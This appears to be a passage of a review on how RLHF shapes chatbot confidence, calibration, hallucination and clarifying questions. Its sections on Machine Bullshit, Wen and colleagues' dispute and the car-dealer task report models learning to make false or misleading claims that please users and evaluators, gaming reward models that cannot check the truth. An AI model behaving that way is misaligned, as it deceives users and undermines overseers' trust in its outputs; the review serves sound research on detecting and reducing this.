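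Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that correcting for length can increase overconfidence. They trained a small Llama model against one of these newer reward models and subtracted points for every token. The model's replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from before training, so in this case the penalty, rather than RLHF alone, caused the overconfidence.

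### How much preference for assurance is justified

Confident answers are often better, so a rater or reward model may be right to favour them. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their level of certainty. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, while random guessing would score 25%. A rater who could not check either answer would therefore do well to choose the emphatic one. Hedging also makes answers less useful to users who need to act. The cautious replies in Hosking and colleagues' experiment came from an instruction to sound unsure about everything, which users would not want from a chatbot that knew the answer.

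*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used. The replies that raters preferred were somewhat more validating of the user on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These findings weaken any claim that raters reward flattery in all cases.

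A reward model should prefer confident answers only when they are correct. Fein and colleagues say that a model with the relevant knowledge should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. The models they tested ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. ArmoRM's preference for high confidence numbers was ten percentage points weaker for worse replies than for better ones, so it was somewhat sensitive to quality, but a justified preference would have switched to low numbers for the worse replies.

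Hedges help people only if they appear on the messages that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI's messages were wrong added hedges to only those messages. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged messages were correct, and the hedges had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. A rater who discounts a chatbot's hedges may therefore have learned from experience that they are unreliable.

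Preferring emphatic answers also makes sense only if the chatbot keeps hedging its weaker ones, and training can change that. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are emphatic and right 53% of the time, and the other half are hedged and right 32% of the time. If training removes the hedges and changes nothing else, every answer is emphatic and only 42.5% are right. Raters originally had good reason to prefer the emphatic answers, but after training on their choices, users can no longer judge from the tone which answers are more likely to be right.

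## Training experiments that compare models before and after RLHF

Researchers test models before and after RLHF to find out whether it makes them more accurate or only more confident. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because the studies start from different models and measure different things.

Comparing an RLHF model with the supervised fine-tuned model it was trained from isolates the effect of RLHF, while comparing it with the pretrained model also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The result can also depend on whether researchers count false claims or measure the share of claims that are false. A chatbot that makes twice as many claims after RLHF may make more false ones even if a larger share of its claims is true.

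### InstructGPT and its two baselines

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, reports that the model made up facts less often than GPT-3. Some later accounts cite the same research as evidence that RLHF made hallucination worse. The post's figures, which combine results from models of three sizes, support both claims.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT (after RLHF) |
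|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Raters measured hallucination by marking replies that contained invented information, on tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the prompt. InstructGPT hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning produced the whole improvement, and RLHF then undid part of it. The gap between InstructGPT and the supervised model is more than nine percentage points in the combined figures, though one reader of Goldberg's post called it small and limited to the largest model. Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%, which widens the gap.

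Raters could check these replies against the text in the prompt, so a lack of information doesn't easily explain the rise. Their instructions may explain some of it. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model may therefore have learned from a laxer standard of truth than the one raters later applied to the chatbot.

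On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, RLHF roughly doubled the score, but the detailed results for the largest models are less uniform. The test counts how many answers are true and how many are both true and informative, since "I have no comment" is never false but is uninformative. Each cell below gives both figures in that order.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
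|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | 28%, 25% | 52%, 27% | 71%, 69% |
| The same examples, plus an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain | 44%, 24% | 85%, 21% | 61%, 32% |

With the examples alone, about half of the true answers from the fine-tuned model, which had not gone through RLHF, were uninformative. InstructGPT gave fewer false answers and many more useful ones, so RLHF improved both measures. With the added instruction, the fine-tuned model was wrong only 15% of the time because it mostly avoided answering, while InstructGPT answered more often and was wrong 39% of the time.

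Raters' preferences may not have caused that reversal. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT was also trained to predict ordinary pretraining text, which the researchers added to stop its scores on standard language tests from falling. Under the cautious prompt, a version without this added training gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 59% of the time, beating the fine-tuned model on both measures. When the prompt included the instruction but no examples, InstructGPT itself was again more truthful than the fine-tuned model, by 82% to 67%.

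InstructGPT also hedged too much at times. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which the reward model then learned to score highly. If they are right, RLHF can increase expressed doubt as well as confidence, depending on what developers ask raters to reward.

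More hedging didn't always come with fewer made-up claims. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT's reply was that there was no clear answer. The reply then attributed several theories to "some experts", including one in which the sock helps the brain leave its altered state, and added that no hard evidence supported them. Despite the cautious wording, it accepted a false premise and included made-up experts who believe it.

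### GPT-4 became more accurate and less calibrated

OpenAI reported a clearer improvement for GPT-4. According to its launch page, *GPT-4*, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but much better after RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also credits training after pretraining with better results on measures of factuality. The TruthfulQA comparison starts from the pretrained model, so it may include gains from supervised fine-tuning. It also tested whether GPT-4 could tell a fact from attractive false statements, which is easier than writing several paragraphs without inventing anything.

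According to OpenAI's documentation of its safety work, GPT-4's reward model learned from both ordinary human preferences and comparisons designed to reduce hallucination. To make these comparisons, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a prompt and a reply. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in the reply, rewrote it without them, and checked the new version. If it found none, the original and the rewrite became a training pair, with the rewrite as the better reply. Otherwise it tried again, up to five times. OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

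In the coffee machine example, this procedure could produce two replies that differed only in the step about the steam button, and the reward model would learn to prefer the reply without it. A rater without a coffee machine could not have taught it that preference. But GPT-4 was also the checker, so any invented claim it mistook for fact would have stayed in the preferred reply. The result shows that RLHF with such comparisons can accompany large gains in accuracy, but it provides little evidence about what effect raters' unaided preferences would have had.

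GPT-4's calibration error on a multiple-choice test increased after post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints OpenAI's calibration curves from the test and interprets the increase as a trade-off for reduced hallucination.

RLHF can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the pretrained model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. On questions like this, the answer with 70% is right 70% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. If it picks answers at random in these proportions, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Suppose the reward model then scores A 0.41 points higher than B, the gap that a 60% preference among raters produces. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 99%, but it is right only about 70% of the time.

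*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation in general terms. Pretraining encourages a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer occurs, while reinforcement learning encourages it to put its probability on the answers people prefer. Users don't see these probabilities when they read GPT-4's replies.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the damage to the conversational format. It cites a finding that models fine-tuned to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier message than when the user supplies it. The chatbot might therefore give the step about the steam button a higher probability just because it had already suggested that step.

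### Asking a chatbot how sure it is

Tian and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can still state a reasonable confidence level after RLHF. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and two versions of Claude questions from trivia, school science and TruthfulQA sets. Developers of commercial chatbots often don't release their models' internal probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They compared that share with the confidence the model stated when asked.

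The table gives calibration error on TruthfulQA (lower is better). For the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the answer it rated most likely.

| Model | Share of ten replies | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
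| Claude 1 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated sampling, especially when the models had to consider alternatives first. On trivia, asking GPT-4 for a single guess and its probability lowered its calibration error from 0.078 to 0.024. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help in the same way.

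These results are evidence that a chatbot retains some usable information about its own uncertainty after RLHF. They don't show whether RLHF improves stated confidence, because the table compares two ways of measuring confidence in models that had all gone through RLHF. Tian and colleagues compared Llama 2's internal probabilities before and after RLHF and found that it generally made them less well calibrated. Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training, with mixed results.

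Ordinary users also don't ask for four guesses with probabilities. A chatbot could tell the coffee machine's owner to hold the steam button for eight seconds, and say only when asked that this has a 30% chance of working. Training on raters' preferences could have removed that doubt from the first reply, even though the model can still express it when asked.

### An attempt to damage calibration deliberately

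In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used a far harsher reward than any rater would give. Sahoo planted a wrong answer in each prompt. The model, Qwen3-8B, earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording could earn up to half a point more. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers and left a third unchanged.

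On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.097 for the unchanged model, 0.099 for the copy with correct answers and 0.103 for the copy with the harmful reward. A difference of 0.006 or more would arise by chance in about 38% of such comparisons, so the experiment did not detect the collapse named in the paper's title. Accuracy also changed little, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

After a standard statistical correction of the models' probabilities, calibration error was 0.042 for the copy trained with the harmful reward and 0.037 for the copy trained with correct answers. Sahoo interprets this gap as lasting damage from the reward. But the unchanged model had a higher error, 0.060, after the same correction, so the figures give little support to that interpretation.

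The training may have been too short or too weak to have much effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B already corrected the planted answer in two out of three sampled replies, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model further limited how much the model could change. The test also measured only the probabilities of options A to D. Training could have made the model's prose much more assured without changing these probabilities, and the test would have missed it.

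### Longer answers contain more errors

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on multi-part answers. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 requests with human-written replies. The fine-tuned model then wrote several replies to each request in a further set and scored how well each reply followed instructions. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the model on pairs of its own high- and low-scoring replies.

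No human raters took part in that last stage, so strictly speaking this is training on a model's preferences. Like the preferences OpenAI described in its trainers, they favoured long, detailed replies. After training, replies to general requests were 64% longer. In a head-to-head comparison judged by GPT-4, the new model beat the fine-tuned one 73% of the time.

An automatic checker measured accuracy by splitting each reply into single facts and looking them up. The arrows show the change from the fine-tuned model to the one with preference training.

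| Requests | True facts per reply | False facts per reply | Average share of facts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| General factual questions | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA, a mixed set of requests that need knowledge | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The numbers of true and false facts both rose on all three sets. On biographies, the reply gained 3.5 true facts and 8.2 false ones, so the added detail was much less reliable than the original. On general questions, it gained slightly more true facts than false ones, and the average share of true facts rose. A study measuring that share would therefore report an improvement on general questions, even though a count of errors would show harm on all three sets.

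Even that share depends on how researchers average it. The last column gives every reply equal weight regardless of length, which suits a reader who wants to know how much to trust a typical reply. A reader who wants to know how much to trust a typical fact would instead pool all the facts in the FAVA replies, and by that measure the share that were true rose from 45% to 51%.

These results fit the earlier calculation, in which raters add up the merits of each claim and longer replies score higher. In the researchers' example of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actor, the preference-trained model wrote a detailed biography with many false facts, while the fine-tuned model wrote a short one.

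Supervised fine-tuning increased false facts in biographies more than preference training did. The pretrained model, given five examples, wrote 13.5 false facts per biography. Fine-tuning on human-written replies raised this to 26.8, and preference training added another 8.2. The experiment therefore supports both the explanation that models learn to hallucinate from preference training and the rival explanation that they learn it by imitation.

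Lin and colleagues reduced the errors by adding preference pairs that favoured the more accurate of two replies. False facts per biography fell from 35.0 to 30.3, and the new model won 51.7% of comparisons with the standard version, so it had not become less helpful. When the researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own replies to factual requests instead of human-written ones, false facts fell to 28.5.

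### Preferring true answers that the model doesn't know

A smaller experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on whether better fact-checking by raters would solve the problem. Lin and colleagues generated biographies using a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Without retrieved documents, 39% of the model's claims were true, compared with 55% when it had them.

The researchers then trained the model to prefer the more accurate biographies to the ones written from memory, and tested it without the documents. The share of true facts fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and the number of false facts rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. The model had learned to write the kind of detail that the documents supplied, and without them it made details up.

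This applies Schulman's explanation of hallucination to preferences. Careful raters would probably have chosen the biographies based on documents, since they contained more true information. Their choices would still have taught the model a habit it lacked the knowledge to support. In the coffee machine example, a rater could correctly prefer a reply that quotes the manual, and training on that choice could make a chatbot without access to manuals more likely to invent a procedure.

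The harm depended on where the preferred replies came from. When the researchers used only biographies the model had written from memory and preferred those with more true facts, the share of true facts rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. PPO also trains the chatbot on its own replies, so an invented detail can lower the score if the reward model detects it. Direct preference optimisation on replies from a better-informed source doesn't provide this correction.

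### A shopping assistant with unwelcome information

In the earlier arithmetic, a chatbot that knew the right answer did best by giving it, but this assumes that raters reward the truth even when it disappoints them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting where raters might not reward the truth.

The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without concern for whether it is true. The researchers used a simulated marketplace in which a user asks an assistant for a product with some feature, such as 5G support. The assistant has a table of product features, but the user sees only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The table listed the cheapest product as having the requested feature in one version and as lacking it in another, and gave no information about that feature for the product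 in the third.

One experiment compared a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters before and after RLHF that optimized for how satisfied users were before they could learn how their purchase had turned out. It measured how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
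| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table didn't contain the relevant information, the assistant said it didn't know in 62% of cases before RLHF and 10% after. With the three versions weighted equally, the share of replies that matched the table fell from about 71% to 44%. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating.

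The rise in false claims about features the product lacked is the more striking result because the assistant had the correct information in its context, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those claims. They are closer to sycophancy than to guesses, and they show that a pleasant falsehood can earn more reward than the truth.

To test whether training had changed the model's knowledge or only its statements, the researchers defined a Bullshit Index:

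BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the model's internal probability that a statement is true, which the researchers read from its answer to a multiple-choice question, y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index near 0 means that the model's assertions are strongly correlated with its internal probabilities, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that consistently asserts what it rates as false also scores near 0 and does not count as indifferent to the truth.

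The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than much more confused about it. The index is an imperfect measure of that change, because when a model says yes in nearly every case, y varies too little for the probabilities to follow it closely, and the index tends to be high whatever the reason for saying yes. The table of claims is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion about behaviour.

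The researchers also looked for true but misleading statements, which a check for false statements alone would miss. An example is praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Such statements became much more common in the marketplace, and the estimated harm each one did to users' decisions nearly doubled.

The effects were smaller on 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, where four forms of misleading language each rose by roughly 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the marketplace. A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the human judges agreed with one another very little, so the labels for vaguer categories such as empty rhetoric deserve less weight than the counts of explicit claims.

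The marketplace is also close to the worst case for honesty. A user who sees only the price cannot catch a false claim about a feature when rating, so the detection rate d in the earlier arithmetic is near zero. Raters of a commercial chatbot can check some claims, know some subjects and follow instructions about honesty. The experiment shows how far training can push a model toward false claims without those safeguards.

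### A dispute over persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at the task. The tasks were programming and reading comprehension, in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. They described their training as a standard process and the misleading behaviour as unintended.

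Other researchers, who had hoped to build on this work, examined the code and published a criticism. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the chatbot's argument, but not the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. The chatbot received only the opening of the story. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the critics estimated that the opening was not enough to answer the question in about 88% of training cases. Under those conditions, the chatbot had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

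The critics first repeated the original training and got a similar result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. Their model also learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the chatbot to reason before answering. In the new instructions, they also told the reward model which of the chatbot's quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

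To separate the effects of these changes, the critics kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing story seems to explain why the chatbot failed to learn, while the decline in the original experiment may have depended on the older model or its instructions. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and re-ran the reading task with only one of its two reward models.

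The researchers raised similar doubts about the programming task without testing them. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the chatbot's programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. Regardless of the reward, the length limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for a person to check.

In a reply published with the criticism, the paper's researchers said the weaknesses in the reward models were deliberate and represented human raters who don't have time to read a long source. They had not instructed the models to deceive, shown them examples of deception or rewarded it explicitly. They also said that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these choices, and that earlier studies with similarly uninformed judges had given those judges help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool for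 checking quotations.

The two groups' results conflict less than their views do. Training improved persuasion when the reward model could not check the answer and the chatbot could not find it, but the same kind of training improved accuracy when both had the story. The groups still dispute which setup is closer to commercial practice, and that probably differs between requests. A rater who compares a summary with its source is in a situation like the critics' setup, while a rater who reads about an unfamiliar coffee machine is in the situation that Wen and colleagues wanted to represent. The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

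### From one reward to a laboratory's mixture

An experiment that trains one model with one reward can show that the reward caused a change, provided the researchers test the right starting model, but not what the same reward would do as one of many parts of a training process. Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 models and found that Meta's Llama 2 Chat wrote 43.6 false facts per biography, while their own preference-trained version wrote 35.0. They took this as a sign that commercial training may also encourage hallucination. But Meta had used its own undisclosed data for both fine-tuning and preferences, so the comparison doesn't show which of them produced the errors.

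Reward signals can also interact. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, discusses an update in which a newly added reward signal overpowered the main ones and made a chatbot sycophantic. The lecture's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve. The developer's standard tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Only expert testers noticed that something "felt off", and the developer's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

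A bias that looks small in a separate experiment could therefore dominate a commercial model, and a large one could disappear if other rewards counteract it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the added accuracy pairs partly counteracted the bias. To measure how much human preferences contribute to a chatbot's false statements, its developer would have to train a second version the same way but without those preferences, then count the false statements in both.

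## Experiments that reward a whole conversation or its outcome

Most of the training described so far, including Sparrow's, scores each reply as soon as the chatbot has written it. Several research groups have instead scored the finished conversation, or waited until the user had acted on the advice. A score given then can reflect trouble that a confident false answer caused two messages after it appeared.

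### A question that pays off later

Suppose a user asks how to turn off the descaling light without saying which coffee machine they own. The chatbot can guess and give five steps, or it can ask for the model number. A rater scores each reply from 0 to 1 after reading the conversation up to that point. The scores here are invented.

| Assistant's turn | Guess that fails | Guess that works | Question first |
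|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives five steps: 0.8 | Gives five steps: 0.8 | Asks for the model number: 0.3 |
| 2 | Light still on, suggests a longer press: 0.4 | Says how often to descale: 0.8 | Gives the steps for that model: 0.9 |
| 3 | Sends the user to the manual: 0.2 | Compares descalers: 0.8 | Says how often to descale: 0.8 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If training scores only the next reply, the guess earns 0.8 and the question 0.3, whether or not the steps work. If training adds up all three turns, a guess with probability q of working earns 1.4 + q on average, so the question earns more whenever q is below 60%. The chatbot should still guess when nearly every machine uses the same procedure.

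The last column assumes that the chatbot knows the right steps once it has the model number. If it has no information about that machine, the number doesn't help, and the chatbot must again choose between inventing a step and admitting that it doesn't know. A clarifying question can only supply information the user left out, so some researchers also reward abstention in multi-turn tasks.

Adding up the scores of individual replies can favor a longer conversation over a better one. Six mediocre replies scored 0.4 each would total 2.4, more than the 1.8 from two good replies that solve the problem and score 0.9 each. Most of the experiments therefore score the finished conversation as a whole.

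*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the conflict. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. A second reply asks about the user's requirements first. A language model judging helpfulness rated the first reply, which looked more complete, above the second. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the results, the second reply scored much higher. It led to code that passed every test, while the first reply's code was still wrong after the user had corrected some of its assumptions.

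### Comparing two finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater must see how the user responds and what the chatbot then does to tell whether asking for details is better than answering. Their method collects one judgement comparing two complete conversations that start from the same prompt.

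A preference model compares two conversations and estimates the probability that the first is better. An ordinary reward model instead scores each conversation separately, but a single score can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Because a preference model gives no score to maximise, training aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium.

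The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeats these steps:

1. The policy holds two conversations from the same prompt, with another model playing the other speaker.
2. The preference model estimates which conversation is better.
3. A further model estimates, at each turn, how the finished conversation is likely to fare. A reply earns credit if the result is better than that estimate.
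4. The algorithm makes replies with more credit more likely, subject to a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In its exact form, the update is:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · πₜ(y | x)^(1−αη) · e^(ηQ(x, y))

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a possible reply, πₜ is the current policy and μ is the starting model. The number η sets the size of each update, and α sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Q is the probability that the finished conversation will win if the chatbot gives reply y now, minus the expected penalty. The optimal policy for ordinary RLHF has a similar exponential factor, but with the score of the reply itself in place of Q.

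Suppose conversations win 60% of the time when the chatbot asks for the model number and 45% of the time when it guesses. If η is 2 and we ignore the penalty, one update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Ten updates would multiply the odds by about 20 if the percentages stayed the same.

The researchers call this self-play because the policy's conversations compete with each other. It differs from Sparrow's self-play, in which one model wrote both sides of a conversation. The researchers prove that the exact algorithm approaches the equilibrium, but the version for language models uses approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

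They tested it on a teaching task. The policy plays a teacher who explains a topic to a simulated student, who may prefer discussion, lectures or practical work. The teacher isn't told which, so asking early can improve the rest of the lesson. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models for both roles on example lessons written by Google's Gemini Ultra. Gemini, rather than people, also supplied the preference judgments on the lessons.

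With Gemini as the judge, the better of two MTPO variants beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and in at least 93% when it had three billion. Multi-turn RLHF, which gives the finished conversation an ordinary reward score, also beat single-turn RLHF, in 55% of comparisons with the smaller teacher and 82% with the larger one.

Looking ahead was not enough by itself. One single-turn baseline compared two replies by continuing the conversation from each and judging the endings. With a smaller model as judge, it won only 48.5% of comparisons against the baseline that judged replies without continuing the conversation. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become outdated as the policy changes, because they are based on how the old policy would have continued.

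The instructions given to Gemini asked for clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation and a student who felt comfortable asking questions. They did not mention accuracy, so a teacher who gave a lively lesson with errors in the periodic table could still be preferred. In a second task, a simulated car dealer earned a reward equal to the sale price. MTPO learned to sell at about the same price as an algorithm that received the price directly. Rewarding a whole conversation encourages planning but does not require the plan to be honest. A dealer that lied about a car would have lost reward only if the lie lowered the sale price.

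### Learning from the chatbot's own earlier turns

When developers train on stored dialogues, the earlier assistant messages usually come from another model or an older version of the chatbot, so the chatbot gets little practice continuing from its own mistakes. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called REFUEL. The chatbot talks to a user simulator (Llama 3.1 70B) for up to five turns. REFUEL then returns to a random turn, has the chatbot write an alternative reply, and continues the conversation from there to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

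The new policy π′ is fitted to satisfy this equation as closely as possible:

(1/η) · [ln(π′(y₁)/π(y₁)) − ln(π′(y₂)/π(y₂))] = R₁ − R₂

The two replies are y₁ and y₂, and R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the conversations that followed. If asking for the model number led to a score of 2.0 and guessing led to 1.4, then with η = 1 the odds of asking rather than guessing would be multiplied by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

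The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' replies to those of the original eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both baselines used REBEL, the single-turn method from which the researchers developed REFUEL.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, after stored dialogues | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Last reply only, after the policy's own dialogues | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
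| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

By the fifth turn, the baseline trained on stored dialogues had lost its early lead, and the other two methods scored almost the same. Each figure comes from 500 test samples, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Training the model on its own conversations seems to explain most of the improvement at the fifth turn, while scoring future turns contributed less, if anything.

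REFUEL also did better than these baselines in a second set-up, where the user's questions came from existing dialogues and didn't depend on the chatbot's answers. Such a user can't report that the chatbot's advice failed, so at least some of the gain must come from something else.

Gao and colleagues did not report how often the models asked clarifying questions or made false claims. The experiment with the user simulator used the reward model ArmoRM, which Leng and colleagues found to favour high stated confidence even in worse replies. It may have the same bias when it scores a complete conversation.

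### Effects on clarifying questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see only the next reply prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". They tested an alternative to this kind of rating on short factual questions from Google searches. Some of these questions have several reasonable interpretations, such as a question about football, which may mean different sports to different people.

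For each question, the researchers simulated one user per expected answer. If the chatbot asked for clarification, each user replied according to their own interpretation, and the chatbot then answered. The preferred first reply was the one that gave the most users the answer they expected. A direct answer won any tie, which discouraged unnecessary questions.

The researchers measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when expected answers are missing or wrong ones are included. Models that always asked a question scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher when trained on simulated outcomes than when trained with a reward model built from single-turn preferences.

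A more realistic version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it asked in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 56% after training on simulated outcomes, and F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. They were somewhat better matched to whether the model could answer correctly without asking, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choices.

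The simulated users may also have been unusually helpful. On questions that human annotators had marked as unambiguous, a Llama 2 model that answered directly scored 25.4, while the best model that always asked a clarifying question first scored 38.3. The user simulator was given the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses that stated it outright, but the remaining ones could still contain hints that a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

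Wu and colleagues gave CollabLLM a broader reward. For each reply, their program simulates a limited number of future turns and averages this score over the resulting conversations:

R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success measures how closely the final answer, code or document matches a reference solution. The second term is a penalty for long conversations, scaled by λ. The third is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on coding conversations, then tested it on a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions.

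| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

CollabLLM asked clarifying questions about three times as often when it should have, but it also asked them unnecessarily in 28% of the cases where the request was clear, up from about 10%. On a separate set of hard mathematics problems, a version trained for that task reached the right final answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the original model. The researchers did not count false statements made before the final answer.

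They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already provided.

### Feedback after the outcome

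A conversation can end before anyone discovers that a claim was false. In ordinary RLHF, a rater must predict whether the chatbot's advice will work, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects feedback after a simulated outcome. The chatbot's claims can't change that outcome if a separate simulation determines it without reading them.

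The main experiment used a marketplace like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and buys one of three products or nothing. In the ordinary version, the shopper gives feedback immediately, while in the hindsight version, the shopper first learns whether the product has the required feature. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated both the shopper and the outcome.

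The researchers measured the true value of each decision separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

Trained on immediate feedback, a Llama 2 assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its users' decisions was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true value to 0.18. This version had learned to admit when no product met the requirement. Replacing the outcome simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model reduced true value only to 0.12.

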